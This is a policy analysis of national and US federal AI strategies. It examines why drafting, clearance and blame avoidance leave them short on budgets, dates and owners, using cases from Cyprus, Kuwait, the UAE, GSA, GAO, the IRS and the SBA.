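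Iluobe and Selvan (2026) reached a more favourable result for Africa in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, which covers the strategies and policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the African Union. One of their ratings, "Framework Depth", measures how specific a document is about institutions, including how it will be carried out, monitored and enforced. They rated the African Union and twelve of the countries "substantive". Only Mauritania received the lower rating of "moderate".

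If these ratings are right, African strategies contain far more practical detail than the Brookings review suggests. Nigeria's, for example, includes a formal framework for assessing risks. But Iluobe and Selvan do not explain what separates a substantive document from a moderate one. A rating that nearly every document receives is also little help in telling good strategies from bad. Eight of GAO's nine documents had some of the required activities, milestones and measures, and a lenient reader might have rated all eight substantive too.

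Iluobe and Selvan's conclusions are more cautious than their ratings. They warn that strategies often contain aspirations that governments cannot soon carry out. Their main argument is about safety, which they rated low in six of the thirteen countries, while every country strongly emphasized economic development. They also found few institutions or monitoring systems for longer-term risks, such as the concentration of power in a few AI companies or states. A strategy with detailed provisions for promoting AI can therefore still have very few for controlling it.

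Comparing a government's old and new documents gives mixed results. The Defense Department now has a process for reviews and indicators that it lacked in 2018. The European Commission kept its 2018 investment targets in the 2021 plan, although investment elsewhere had grown quickly. Canada began with a funded programme in 2017, but only two of the 60 key actions it published in 2026 had dates. Faveri and Bhasin saw more mentions of technical principles such as reliability after 2020, but their sample has too few strategies from most years to establish a trend, with 18 from 2019 but only three from 2017 and five from 2025. Strategies may have become somewhat more specific since 2020, but nobody has shown this by scoring old and new ones against the same list.

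### What a reading of the text cannot show

A strategy without a budget may still have money behind it. The budget of the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center rose from $89 million in the 2019 fiscal year to $278.2 million in 2021. During that period, the department issued all nine of the documents that failed GAO's test on resources, so those documents were a very poor guide to its spending. Strategies are also a poor guide to spending in the EU countries that pay for AI through general digital programmes.

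The missing figures can still be a problem. In April 2021 the center gave Congress an inventory of 685 budget accounts that included AI work, but it could not total the spending because AI has no budget line of its own. The inventory also left out classified projects. If the department did not know its total AI spending, its drafters could hardly have put the figure in a strategy. They left it out for that reason as well as from the habit of putting details elsewhere.

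Text coding also cannot show whether anyone kept a promise. A Navy official told GAO that some actions in the Navy's annex were proposals that nobody carried out, but a coder would have counted them as planned activities. To learn what was done, a researcher has to look outside the document for evidence such as a ship, a grant or trained staff.

The Brookings Institution's *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries*, a follow-up on the same 34 plans, compared governments' stated aims with conditions in each country. The aims for research and data matched those conditions. However, some governments that claimed to want AI for public services lacked the conditions to support it, and the researchers suspected other motives. The comparison helps test whether an aim is plausible, but a government may not carry out a plausible aim, and it may intend to build what it does not yet have.

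Two people may also code the same text differently. They could easily agree that a document mentions research, but would find it much harder to agree that its framework is "substantive". Neither Faveri and Bhasin nor Iluobe and Selvan report a rate of agreement between coders in their methods descriptions. Faveri and Bhasin did at least record the passage behind each code, so someone else could repeat the work.

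Two coders can agree on a high percentage of strategies by chance. If each picked 71 of the 74 strategies at random and marked them as supporting research, they would still agree on about 92% of the 74. Researchers therefore often use statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which discount the agreement expected by chance.

GAO's scoring method was the most careful. Two analysts scored each document, and a third resolved their differences without knowing who had given which score. All three then discussed any remaining discrepancies until they agreed. GAO did not publish how often the first two analysts differed. That figure would be useful because 30 of the 90 scores in its table are "partly", the rating that depends most on an analyst's judgement.

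## How drafting and clearance weaken commitments

Many people can add or object to a sentence in a draft AI strategy, but few of them control the money or staff needed to turn that sentence into a commitment. Cyprus is a useful case because its government published a draft in July 2026 and approved a revised version in November, so outsiders could see some of what changed.

### From the mandate to the first draft

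A strategy begins with a mandate, usually from a cabinet or head of government, that sets who will write the document and how much authority they have. Cyprus's cabinet created a National AI Taskforce with "an advisory role", according to Fast Forward's *Cyprus Establishes National AI Taskforce*. A report published by the Council of the EU describes the taskforce's job as making recommendations for a national strategy. Its members could therefore propose a new fund or authority but not commit a ministry to paying for one.

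A mandate can also specify what the document must contain, as OMB's 2025 template did and the Pentagon's 2018 order did not.

A task force brings in expertise and a wide range of subjects. Cyprus's task force had 11 members from government, business and universities, and was chaired by the country's chief scientist, Demetris Skourides (CBN's *Cyprus launches public consultation on National AI strategy*). A presentation on its work, Chli (2025), *Η δράση της Εθνικής Εξειδικευμένης Επιτροπής Κύπρου για την ΤN*, lists five discussion groups, on research, the economy, education, infrastructure and legislation. The infrastructure group's subjects included investment, but no group was about what the whole programme would cost or who would run it. Dividing the work this way gives every subject an advocate but nobody a reason to shorten the list, which may be why the draft has eight priority sectors,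 six research areas and 16 "flagship" projects.

Members from outside government have interests as well as knowledge. In *Michael Kyprianou’s leading role in formulating Cyprus’s newly published National AI Strategy*, the law firm Michael Kyprianou & Co LLC announced that it had directed the draft's legal section through a partner on the taskforce and looked forward to supporting the strategy's implementation. Its lawyers probably knew the subject better than most officials, but they could only recommend legislation for ministers to propose and parliament to pass.

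The drafters also need to know what the rest of government is doing, which a central office can find out through a data call, a request for agencies to send in material. Agencies mostly send descriptions of existing projects, because that is what they have ready. An official can copy a running project's name, purpose and budget from an earlier document in an afternoon. To make a new promise, an agency has to design the work, find the money and get a senior official's approval. Even an agency keen to promise more would struggle to do that in the few weeks it has to reply.

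The OECD survey of EU governments shows what such a request can produce. Its chapter on Cyprus describes a national centre that offers high-performance computing to universities, companies and public bodies, and DiGiNN, an innovation hub that the EU and the Cypriot government jointly fund. The OECD had asked about progress, so it was bound to hear mainly about existing work, but a drafter who pasted these entries into a strategy would still have a page describing current activity.

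Drafters can also take firm dates from existing projects. In Cyprus's draft, some of the most precise deadlines were for the government's cloud computing platform, which officials were already buying. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus sets out ambitious roadmap for artificial intelligence* reported that work would start in September 2026, that the first part would be complete by December, and that three government applications would move to the platform by March 2027. For the new national AI infrastructure, the drafters promised only a roadmap, a governance model and a funding plan by 2028. The taskforce could copy the cloud dates from a project plan, but nobody had yet made the decisions needed to set a construction date for the new infrastructure.

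### Consultation, clearance and launch

Consultation brings in criticism from people who are not responsible for funding the strategy. The Cypriot government invited comments until August 31 and said it would include them "where deemed appropriate", which let officials decide which ones to use. In Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus puts humans in charge of its AI future* (2026), Skourides called the draft a proposed direction rather than a finished plan.

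Several respondents asked for what the draft lacked. A critique in Cyprus Mail found no consolidated budget and no clear owner for each programme. For example, a new National AI Authority and the taskforce both had a role in monitoring in the draft. The main timetable used overlapping periods such as "0–8 months" and "6–12 months". Andreou and Tziouvas, two academics at the Cyprus University of Technology, thought the general direction was sound but wanted clear responsibilities, multi-year funding and measurable indicators.

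The Cyprus Computer Society, a professional body with more than 1,500 members, submitted 33 recommendations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus AI strategy needs measurable results, CCS says*. It asked for a single costed plan and asked who would be accountable for missed targets. It also asked for new rules on AI agents, copyright, deepfakes and accessibility, and for seats on the committees that the strategy would create. Consultation can therefore make a strategy longer as well as make its commitments firmer. It may also do little to set deadlines or assign responsibility, as was the case with Canada's consultation.

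During clearance, other agencies and central offices can object to the draft before publication. Each reviewer has most reason to check the sentences that affect its own powers, staff and money. Reviewers find the most to object to in commitments specific enough to check, because whoever is named has to do the work and any stated sum has to come out of someone's budget. They have almost no reason to object to an accurate description of their own programmes. Drafters can usually settle an objection easily by dropping the date, replacing a ministry's name with the country's, or changing "will build" to "will explore".

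The United States has a formal version of this process for bills and for officials' testimony to Congress. Under OMB's Circular A-19, an agency sends its draft to OMB, which asks other interested agencies for their views and tries to resolve disagreements. The agency may not send Congress a bill that OMB finds conflicts with the president's programme. The circular does not cover strategies, but it shows that a central office can decide which objections count as well as collect them.

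The finance ministry's review raises the harder problem of whether anyone has agreed to pay. If nobody has, the drafters can delay the strategy, delete the promise, or keep the promise and leave out the money. Canada separates policy approval from budget decisions, which favours the last option. Cyprus's drafters described how officials would set budgets later, without giving a budget. They wrote that budgets would follow performance goals agreed between the finance ministry and the Deputy Ministry of Research, Innovation and Digital Policy, which was in charge of the strategy.

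Governments can avoid this by finishing the plan before the launch. Portugal's cabinet approved its national AI agenda, an action plan for 2026 to 2030 and a governance model in a single resolution (PLMJ's *National Artificial Intelligence Agenda 2026-2030*). Cyprus's cabinet approved an anti-fraud strategy together with a five-year action plan (Cyprus News Agency's *Cyprus approves first national anti fraud strategy to protect EU financial interests*). The anti-fraud plan was probably easier to complete, because protecting EU funds from fraud is a narrower task than spreading AI through an economy.

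For the launch, ministers and their press staff add a foreword, success stories and a few headline numbers. The fixed launch date also limits how long officials can argue. If two ministries still disagree a week before the launch about which of them should be responsible for a programme, the quickest solution is to name neither in the text.

### A simple model of clearance

Suppose that twelve agencies review a draft, that any one of them can block a sentence, and that they decide independently. If each agency passes a commitment with probability 0.9, the commitment has about a 28% chance (0.9^12) of staying in the draft. If each passes a harmless description with probability 0.99, the description has about an 89% chance (0.99^12).

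A draft that began with 100 commitments and 100 descriptions would, on average, end with 28 commitments and 89 descriptions. Commitments would fall from half of the sentences to about a quarter, even though each agency accepted nine out of ten commitments and none wanted an empty strategy.

The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky used this kind of calculation in *Implementation* (1973), their study of a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California. They counted 70 agreements that the programme needed. Even with a 99% chance of securing each one, the chance of securing all 70 is just under half. They were explaining why officials struggled to carry out a programme, but the same arithmetic applies when drafters weaken a text.

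The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.99 are only illustrations. The results also depend heavily on how the agencies behave, as the next table shows.

| Assumption | Commitments that survive | Descriptions that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve independent agencies | 28% | 89% |
| Twelve agencies that always agree with one another | 90% | 99% |
| Twelve independent agencies, with a central office that overrules half of their objections | 54% | 94% |
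| Eleven lenient agencies and a finance ministry that blocks half of all commitments | 45% | 89% |
| Four independent agencies | 66% | 96% |

Agencies often object for the same reason, such as a programme's lack of funding. If all twelve always agreed, they would act as a single reviewer and 90% of commitments would survive. Real agencies probably fall between full agreement and full independence, so the basic model is likely to overstate the loss. It also leaves out central offices that can overrule objections. An office that overruled half of all objections would nearly double the number of surviving commitments.

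If the finance ministry is strict and the other eleven agencies each pass 99% of commitments, removing all eleven from the process would raise the survival rate only from 45% to 50%. A government in that position would gain more from settling the funding before the draft went out for review than from consulting fewer agencies.

The model also counts every objection as a deletion, although drafters and reviewers usually find it easier to agree on weaker wording. The 72 commitments that fail in the basic case might therefore stay in the document as promises to "support" or "explore" something. The strategy would be as long as before, and readers who had not seen the draft would not know that the commitments had been weakened. Experienced drafters may also leave out promises they expect the finance ministry to reject, so nobody objects and even the drafts do not show the loss.

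### What Cyprus changed between July and November

In the model, reviewers cannot make a sentence stronger, but some of Cyprus's changes did. The next table compares Cyprus Mail's accounts of the draft with press reports on the text the cabinet approved on November 10. The main reports on the approved text are Zakos (2026), *Αυτή είναι η νέα Εθνική Στρατηγική για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, and *Υπουργικό* (2026), which covers a statement by the responsible deputy minister, Nikodimos Damianou.

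| Subject | July draft | What critics wanted | November text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority sectors | Eight, including government | Fewer | Government and five industries |
| Research areas | Six | Fewer | Five |
| Flagship programmes | 16 | Fewer | 12 |
| Economic gains by 2032 | Up to 15% in productivity and 12% in GDP | Adopt them as targets or call them scenarios | A scenario of up to 15% and up to 12%, if the necessary investment happens |
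| AI adoption by 2032 | 50% in one passage and 75% in another | One clear definition | 75% of businesses, up from 9.3% in 2025 |
| Responsibilities | Several bodies with overlapping roles | One accountable owner for each programme | Clearer |
| Costs | No consolidated budget | A single costed plan | Major costs left to a later action plan |

The change to the economic figures is a clear example of softening. Critics had objected that the drafters published no model to explain either number and described several targets as "recommended", which left it unclear whether the government had adopted them. Andreou and Tziouvas suggested reading the figures as scenarios or targets rather than forecasts. The government chose "scenario", the weaker of the two. It also added "up to" to the GDP figure, so even very small growth would now be consistent with it.

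Softening the wording probably improved the strategy in this case. Cyprus's ministers do not control the country's GDP, and a firm promise of 12% would have rested on a calculation that nobody outside government could check. The drafters had already presented the productivity figure as an upper limit that depended on investment, and the final wording is equally cautious about both figures.

The adoption target, by contrast, became stronger between the draft and the final version. The draft gave two percentages that may have referred to different groups, but it did not explain the difference. It also did not define adoption, so the government could have counted a ministry's pilot project or a cheap software subscription. The final target specifies a population, a starting point and a date, so anyone with the right survey data can check it in 2032. It is also ambitious, at about eight times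 the 2025 level. Like Canada's 60% target, however, it depends on businesses that the government does not control.

The cut in priority sectors was smaller than it looks. The government removed education and entrepreneurship from the list and treated the public sector separately, as its main priority, which left finance, health, tourism, legal services and shipping. Education still has a substantial place in the strategy, with a programme to teach children aged 6 to 18 about AI. The education ministry is responsible for the programme, and Damianou said the aim was to measure skills and learning outcomes instead of just how often pupils used AI. Respondents had asked for a named owner and a stated basis for measurement, among other things.

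The government seems to have cut the number of flagship programmes late in the process. Damianou was still presenting 16 on October 14, six weeks after the consultation closed, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Στρατηγική για ΤΝ με 16 εμβληματικά προγράμματα έως το 2032* (2026). The cabinet approved 12 less than four weeks later. Respondents may have prompted the cut, since the Cyprus Mail critique had warned that a small state could not manage so many projects, but ministers or officials could also have had their own reasons. Comparing the two texts cannot show who asked for the change. A government with few specialists is more likely to finish 12 programmes than 16, so the shorter list does not necessarily make the strategy weaker.

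The critics got much less on money and timing. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus approves its AI strategy. Now it must fund it* (2026) reported stronger safeguards and clearer responsibilities, but also a later date for one key deadline and major costs left to a future action plan. The deputy ministry could define a target or rename a forecast largely on its own, whereas a budget needed the finance ministry's agreement. GAO found the same division at the Defense Department. The division persisted in Cyprus even though respondents had told the government, months before the cabinet vote, that the missing budget was the draft's main fault.

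### Many vetoes in Kuwait and few in the United Arab Emirates

If the number of people who can object matters as much as the model implies, governments with fewer vetoes should find it easier to act. Albous, Alboloushi and Lacheret (2025), in *The Future of AI in the GCC Post-NPM Landscape*, compared Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), two wealthy Gulf states that differ in the number of vetoes. They analysed 62 public documents and interviewed 20 people in Kuwait and 19 in the UAE between August 2024 and May 2025. The interviewees included officials, developers and academics.

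In Kuwait, the cabinet, parliament and two technology agencies can each hold up a project. Fourteen of the Kuwaiti interviewees complained that the country had no single decision-making centre. A senior official described getting permission to use a dataset as "three signatures, three calendars". A cloud computing agreement with Google, signed in January 2023, still had not been approved when the researchers finished their work. In the UAE, a minister for AI can issue binding instructions, and one federal office monitors whether agencies follow them. An adviser there said that when the AI office tells ministries to connect their systems, they ask about the deadline rather than the reason.

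Albous and colleagues also compared the wording of the two national strategies. Of the three themes they measured, Kuwait's 2024 strategy gave the most weight to "collaborative governance", meaning joint work between agencies, companies and citizens, but its projects remained stalled. They concluded that the more actors a government names in its strategy, the harder they are to coordinate in practice. This is relevant to Cyprus, whose draft gave roles to a new authority, an interministerial council, the taskforce, specialist committees and AI officers in the ministries.

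The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The researchers measured how prominent certain terms were, not how many organisations each strategy named. The UAE's strategy had the higher frequency score for collaborative governance, 9 against Kuwait's 7. Kuwait's stood out only because it covered the other two themes less. More likely, Kuwait's divided powers caused the delays, and its drafters wrote about collaboration because they knew they would need it.

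The interviews are better evidence, but they concern projects and datasets rather than the wording of drafts. Kuwait and the UAE also differ in their penalties and budget rules, as well as in the number of vetoes. UAE agencies face fines for missing some data-sharing deadlines, while Kuwaiti agencies receive "letters of concern". Dubai's agencies can put savings from one AI project into another, but in Kuwait unspent capital funds lapse at the end of the year. With only two countries to compare, nobody can tell how much each of these differences contributes to the gap.

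The two strategies were equally weak on ethics. Both referred often to fairness, transparency and accountability, but neither set out an enforceable mechanism such as mandatory audits, an external oversight board or fines. In Kuwait, one of the bodies that can block a decision might have removed such a mechanism during clearance. The UAE has far fewer of these bodies, so clearance is a much less convincing explanation for the omission there.

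## Why agencies report existing work instead of promising new results

Agencies often leave promises out of their drafts before reviewers have a chance to weaken them, because listing current projects is safer than making a dated promise that could fail in public. American federal agencies are a good case for studying this choice because the White House told them in April 2025 to publish AI strategies, and auditors have checked much of their reporting on AI.

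### Why blame counts for more than credit

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued that politicians care more about escaping blame than winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Christopher Hood extended the idea to officials and organisations in *The Blame Game* (2011). Blame avoidance means choosing the action least likely to bring criticism, even if it means giving up possible credit. Hood's examples include leaving it unclear who is responsible and following procedures that are hard to fault. An agency does both when it answers every question on an official form but doesn't say who is responsible for any of the work.

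Oliver James and Peter John (2007) studied English local council elections after the government began publishing ratings of councils' performance. Voters punished the ruling parties of councils with the lowest rating, but did not reward those with the highest to a similar degree. Civil servants' careers may not follow the same pattern.

Federal agencies do, however, answer to several oversight bodies that look for failings. In 2026, three of them pressed the Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, on AI. In May, GAO criticised it for not having published an AI inventory until that March. Later that month, the House committee that oversees the SBA approved a bill requiring a yearly report on its use of AI. In September, the SBA's inspector general found that the agency had no finished AI strategy a year after the deadline, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another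 push to step up its AI game* (2026).

Much of this criticism was about missing documents. The inspector general wanted the SBA to finish its strategy and several policies. FedScoop reported that the committee responded to the late inventory by seeking another document, on the benefits and risks of the agency's AI. An agency watching this would reasonably conclude that it should publish something on time, but would learn much less about whether the document had to include any commitments.

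### When a promise is worth making

To illustrate how strong these incentives can be, suppose an agency earns 10 points of credit for keeping a dated promise, loses 20 for missing the date, and earns a certain 2 for listing current work instead. The penalty is twice the reward because that is roughly the ratio psychologists find when they ask people to weigh losses against equal gains.

If the chance of success is *p*, the promise is worth on average 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 30*p* − 20. This is more than 2 only when *p* is above 22/30, about 73%. An agency that is 70% sure it can deliver would therefore do better to say nothing about the future.

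Most projects depend on several things going right. Suppose Congress must provide the money, the key staff must stay, and the team must then finish on time, and each step has a 90% chance. The overall chance is 72.9%, just below the line, although each step looked fairly safe. If the chance of funding falls to 60%, the overall chance drops to 49%, and the agency can expect to lose more than 5 points by making the promise.

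The next table shows what would move the line.

| Change to the example | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| No change | 73% |
| Keeping a promise earns 20 instead of 10 | 55% |
| Missing a promise costs 10 instead of 20 | 60% |
| Missing a promise costs 40 instead of 20 | 84% |
| Listing current work earns nothing | 67% |
| Listing current work costs 5 | 50% |

Harsher punishment for missed promises makes the problem worse, because agencies respond by promising less. They also choose what to promise, and the safest choice is work that is nearly finished. Criticising documents that contain no promises encourages agencies to promise more. In the example, this criticism lowers the chance of success an agency needs before it will make a promise to 50%, even if overseers treat failure the same way as before.

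An agency could also make its promise conditional, such as by promising to finish a system within a year of Congress funding it, so that nobody blames it if the money never comes. With a 60% chance of funding, this conditional promise is worth about 2.6 points, slightly more than listing current work, while an unconditional promise loses more than 5.

Staff turnover further raises the chance of success a promise needs to be worth making. If an official has only a 50% chance of still being in the job at the deadline, the expected credit and blame both halve, but listing current work still earns 2 points immediately. The promise then needs an 80% chance of success.

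The point values are all invented, and the example leaves out an important reason to promise more. A bold plan can help an agency win money, which would make it more likely to deliver what it promised. This reason is stronger for an agency whose budget is growing than for one that expects cuts.

### Uncertain money, scarce staff and guarded autonomy

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, shows how quickly the chance of success can fall. In 2022 Congress gave it about $79.4 billion to spend by 2031. Its 2023 spending plan made AI a key part of its modernisation. GAO reported in March 2026 that later laws had taken away or blocked about two-thirds of the total. The president's budget proposal for 2026 would have removed another $16.5 billion and cut the agency's annual funding by about a fifth. Even a well-run AI programme could have missed deadlines that assumed the original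 funding.

OMB's April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, gave agencies new tasks but no new money. It told them to "allocate appropriate resources" to the required changes, but only Congress can provide new funds. In *Who Governs Government AI?*, Langevin (2026) concluded that the plans agencies wrote in response would not achieve their purpose without funding, staff and political support.

Agencies have also become less able to count on having enough staff. According to Langevin, 317,000 federal workers left the government in 2025. The losses included whole digital teams, such as the AI Corps at the Department of Homeland Security. One research unit at the IRS lost 63 people who had worked on AI full-time or part-time. IRS officials still planned to use more AI, but they had not worked out which skills they lacked. SBA officials could not tell GAO why the agency had failed to publish earlier inventories,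 because the responsible staff had changed and left few records.

The people in charge of AI often have other jobs too. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* found that the chief AI officers at Homeland Security and at Housing and Urban Development were also their departments' chief information officers. Before promising a new system, such an official needs engineers to estimate how long it will take.

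Agencies also have reasons to protect their autonomy. James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agency heads often value control over their own work more than a larger budget. A description of current work gives outsiders much less basis for judging the agency or intervening than a published target does.

OMB itself has resisted committing to a schedule. In 2023, GAO recommended that OMB publish a roadmap for its AI guidance, with timelines where appropriate. OMB disagreed, saying that President Biden's new executive order already contained deadlines. GAO accepted the order as sufficient in July 2024 and closed the recommendation. President Trump revoked the order six months later.

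### What the White House asked for and what agencies published

M-25-21 set many deadlines, but most were for documents, appointments and meetings. *Memo 25-21* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, reproduces the full text.

| Requirement | Deadline | What an agency had to produce |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy (large agencies) | September 30, 2025 | Main current and planned uses, a self-assessment, and "plans or processes" in seven areas |
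| Compliance plan | September 30, 2025, then every two years until 2036 | A plan for following the memorandum, or a statement that the agency neither uses nor expects to use the AI it covers |
| Use-case inventory (not Defense or intelligence agencies) | Every year | An entry for each system that qualifies |
| Safeguards for high-impact AI (not intelligence agencies) | April 3, 2026 | Testing, an impact assessment, monitoring and other protections, or an end to the use |

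Because the first row includes the words "or processes," an agency can meet the requirement by describing either a plan for the future or a process that may have existed for years. OMB's list doesn't require dates, costs or owners in any of the seven areas.

OMB wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly and avoid new bureaucracy, so it told them to use existing tools and processes for governance "whenever possible". An agency that filled its strategy with current arrangements was partly doing as OMB had asked.

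Under M-25-21, an agency must safely stop using a high-impact AI system that doesn't meet the minimum practices by the deadline, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. This rule doesn't apply to the agency's AI strategy.

Many agencies missed even the deadline for publishing. After September 30, FedScoop counted roughly 20 compliance plans and 14 strategies from 22 agencies. It found neither document for nine of the two dozen or so large agencies. Two of the nine, NASA and the Justice Department, mentioned the government shutdown in their replies. By December, National Law Review's *Federal Agencies Roll Out AI Strategy Plans* (2025) covered strategies from agencies including the departments of State, Energy and Veterans Affairs. It found that agencies had converged on infrastructure, data, staff and risk, but OMB had required all of them to write about those subjects, so the overlap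 is weak evidence of their own priorities.

Some agencies reused old text in their compliance plans. The Energy Department described its problems with data and computing in almost the same words as the year before, and the General Services Administration (GSA) left its wording about barriers unchanged. The barriers may well have been the same, but readers could not tell from the repeated text whether anyone had tried to remove them.

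At least one compliance plan clearly promised new work. Homeland Security said in its 2024 plan that it would create a framework for managing AI risks, and it had done so by 2025. Readers can check such a promise by comparing one edition of a plan with the next.

Agencies' plans can also become outdated quickly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its strategy in 2025 and was rewriting it in September 2026, while reorganising its technology office (FedScoop, *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*, 2026).

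### The General Services Administration's strategy

GSA, which manages federal buildings and much of the government's purchasing, is better placed than most agencies to make promises about AI. A month before its strategy was due, it launched USAi, a platform where agencies can test and use commercial AI models. *Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Whitman, 2025) answers OMB's requirements one by one, with each prompt printed above its answer.

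The first prompt is for examples of important uses "currently in use or planned", and GSA sorts its examples into three tiers. The lowest covers a chatbot for GSA staff, and the next covers AI services inside the agency's own applications, such as drafting procurement documents. The top tier includes face matching on Login.gov, the government's sign-in service. The tiers sort systems by complexity and risk, and the strategy gives no dates for moving from one to the next, although it calls them a "clear roadmap".

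The later prompts cover OMB's seven areas. Six ask for a plan and the seventh, on research, asks for "efforts". All seven answers begin in the present tense.

| OMB's prompt | GSA's answer | What would have made it a commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to recruit, train and keep staff | It "is expanding hiring", and all employees have access to basic training | Numbers of hires and trained staff, with dates |
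| Efforts to support research | It has no separate research budget and is "preparing" joint tests with two other federal bodies | A date for the first test |
| Plan to track future investment | Its inventory records funding sources, and data on usage inform its budgets | A date for publishing total AI spending |

The agency's three objectives for improving its use of AI are to "continue to expand" access, "broaden" training, and "advance" shared services for other agencies. Almost any amount of work would meet these objectives. The strategy contains no dated targets and no sums of money.

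GSA may also have reused older text. Its strategy lists the AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology as a planned partner for the joint tests, but the government had renamed that institute in June 2025, nearly four months before the date on the strategy.

The document is still useful because it explains who approves a new system and what evidence they need. Every system in regular use must have a new review each year, and high-impact systems need an independent evaluation plan and real-world test results before GSA deploys them. An auditor could check whether GSA follows these rules, so they are commitments of a kind, but they describe how the agency says it already works rather than what it will achieve next.

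### GAO's own strategy

In August 2026, GAO published its *AI Strategy*, which covers its own use of AI. Because GAO works for Congress, M-25-21 did not apply to it and it did not have to use OMB's template. The section on each of the strategy's five "pillars" ends with the officials responsible, a progress rating and a list of efforts. GAO rated four pillars "developing" and the one on data and infrastructure "foundational", the lowest rating.

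Each of the six efforts under that lowest-rated pillar has someone assigned to it and a recognisable result. For example, the chief data and analytics officer will make an inventory of internal data, and the chief information security officer will add AI risks to the security strategy. None of these promises has a date, but they are still more than GSA offered in most areas.

GAO promised to review its strategy at least once a year and to develop measures of results for every pillar before updating it in 2027. It admitted that it did not yet have processes for tracking the costs and benefits of its AI or linking them to its budget.

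The strategy is incomplete by GAO's own standards. GAO said it would hold itself to the standards it applies to others, and when it audited the Defense Department's strategies, it looked for performance measures and a description of resources. In its own strategy, GAO postponed the measures and gave no dollar amounts. The strategy's lists of responsible officials are also long. The list for the monitoring pillar has ten entries, from the Executive Committee to the chief economist, which makes it hard to know whom to blame if the monitoring fails.

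The comparison suggests that a different format can lead agencies to promise more, but GAO also differs from GSA in other ways. It wrote its strategy almost a year later, and its staff evaluate other agencies' plans for a living. Even so, GAO left out most of the dates and all of the costs, as we would expect if agencies weigh the risk of blame.

### Ninety-four requirements and ten missed dates

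In September 2025 GAO counted 94 current government-wide AI requirements for federal agencies, from five laws, six executive orders and three sets of guidance. Agencies can meet several of them by producing a document, such as an inventory, a strategy or a policy. Requirements can also be withdrawn, which gives agencies a reason to wait before acting on them. Biden's order contained more than 100, and agencies that had not acted on them by January 2025 no longer had to.

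Agencies had a poor record of meeting AI requirements before these changes. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho (2023) examined earlier federal requirements and could verify that agencies had carried out fewer than 40% of them, as Langevin recounts. That share is a minimum, because agencies may have done some of the work without documenting it publicly. Nearly half of the agencies had not published a required inventory.

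GAO's follow-up on its own recommendations is a more direct test of dated promises. In December 2023 it made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, and by July 2025 the agencies had carried out four. Five departments (Agriculture, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security and Interior) had given GAO a total of ten completion dates, between September 2024 and January 2025, for tasks such as correcting their inventories. As of July 2025, GAO did not count any of the ten tasks as complete.

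The true record may be somewhat better, because GAO waits for evidence before it closes a recommendation and a change of president had interrupted the work. But even so, a success rate close to zero would give a cautious official good reason to promise nothing.

The same episode is also evidence that blame does not explain everything. The main visible penalty for missing these dates was light, just the word "Open" on a GAO web page. The departments also gave the dates willingly enough, although an official strategy without dates had seemed normal. This was probably because GAO asked each agency what it would do about a specific fault, so giving no date would itself have looked bad. Agencies seem more willing to set dates when someone asks for them and will notice if none are given.

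### How accurate the inventories are

An agency that describes its existing work makes no promise it could later break, but its description can still be wrong. In its 2023 audit, GAO examined the inventories of 20 agencies, which listed about 1,200 uses of AI in total. Only five agencies had given complete information for every use. The other 15 inventories had gaps or errors, such as omitting a use's stage of development, and two agencies had included systems that they later decided were not AI.

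Only about 200 of the 1,200 uses were in operation, and most of the rest were plans. An agency can drop a planned use and mark its inventory entry as retired the next year, even though the entry looks like a promise.

The IRS inventory shows how difficult it is to keep even a list of AI uses accurate. In June 2025 it listed 126 active uses, up from ten in August 2022. GAO found that more than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the system would benefit the agency. The inventory also left out several AI tools that, according to IRS officials, contractors provided to help build criminal cases. A system for spotting possible insider threats, which the IRS began in November 2022, did not appear until June 2025.

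Part of the apparent growth came from these delays and part from changes in the rules, which required agencies to list even simple statistical models in 2023 but not in 2024. A longer inventory is therefore weak evidence that an agency is doing more with AI. The public inventory also omits 65 of the IRS's 126 uses because they were too sensitive to publish or were exempt as research.

GAO's most serious criticism was that no IRS body managed the agency's AI investments as a whole or checked whether they served its goals, although several oversaw individual AI systems. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, which included better checks on the inventory and a plan for AI staff.

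An internal SBA list from 2024 had 21 AI uses, but officials told GAO that each one had been stopped, paused or never deployed, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. The inventory the agency finally published in 2026 omitted a pilot project to detect fraud in pandemic loans. OMB requires agencies to list pilots, and the SBA had signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir for a fraud prevention pilot two months before publishing the inventory.

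### Why inventories are still worth having

Overseers need to know which systems exist before they can ask whether those systems work or treat people fairly. The inspector general could tell that the fraud pilot was missing only because the SBA had a list that should have included it. Brookings could report that most high-impact systems lacked required information only because OMB had made agencies answer the same questions.

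Some of OMB's questions are substantive, such as which demographic variables a system uses. Langevin describes a Department of Veterans Affairs model that identifies veterans at high risk of suicide and explicitly considers race. Doctors might have good reasons for including race, but veterans and outside researchers can examine those reasons only if they know the model uses it.

In the most important entry, the agency states whether a system is high-impact, meaning that its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to things such as jobs. For a high-impact system in full use, the agency must answer nine further questions about the system's safeguards. M-25-21 requires the safeguards, and the inventory lets outsiders see which systems the agency thinks must have them, so a truthful description can lead to real obligations.

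Agencies also have a reason to say that a system is not high-impact, since high-impact systems require safeguards. SBA managers said this of their fraud pilot, although it could flag people's loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed. Pilots can be exempt from the safeguards if they are small, short and certified by the chief AI officer, but the classification would matter a great deal if the SBA expanded the system.

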